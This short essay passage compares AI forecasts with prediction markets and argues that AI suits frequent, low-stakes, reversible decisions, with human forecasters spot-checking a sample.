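An AI can also answer the exact question a decision depends on, whereas a market's contract may cover something slightly different. Traders can profit from a badly worded contract even when the result goes against its obvious meaning, but someone asking an AI can explain what they meant.

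This argument is strongest for decisions that are frequent, low-stakes and easy to reverse, because their outcomes are known quickly, mistakes do little harm, and the results build the track record needed for larger decisions. Where there is no market price, the managers can use a historical rate as the default and pay human forecasters to answer a small random sample of the questions as a check. The argument is much weaker for a single irreversible decision about the distant future, where an $8 forecast may be the best available and still deserve little weight.
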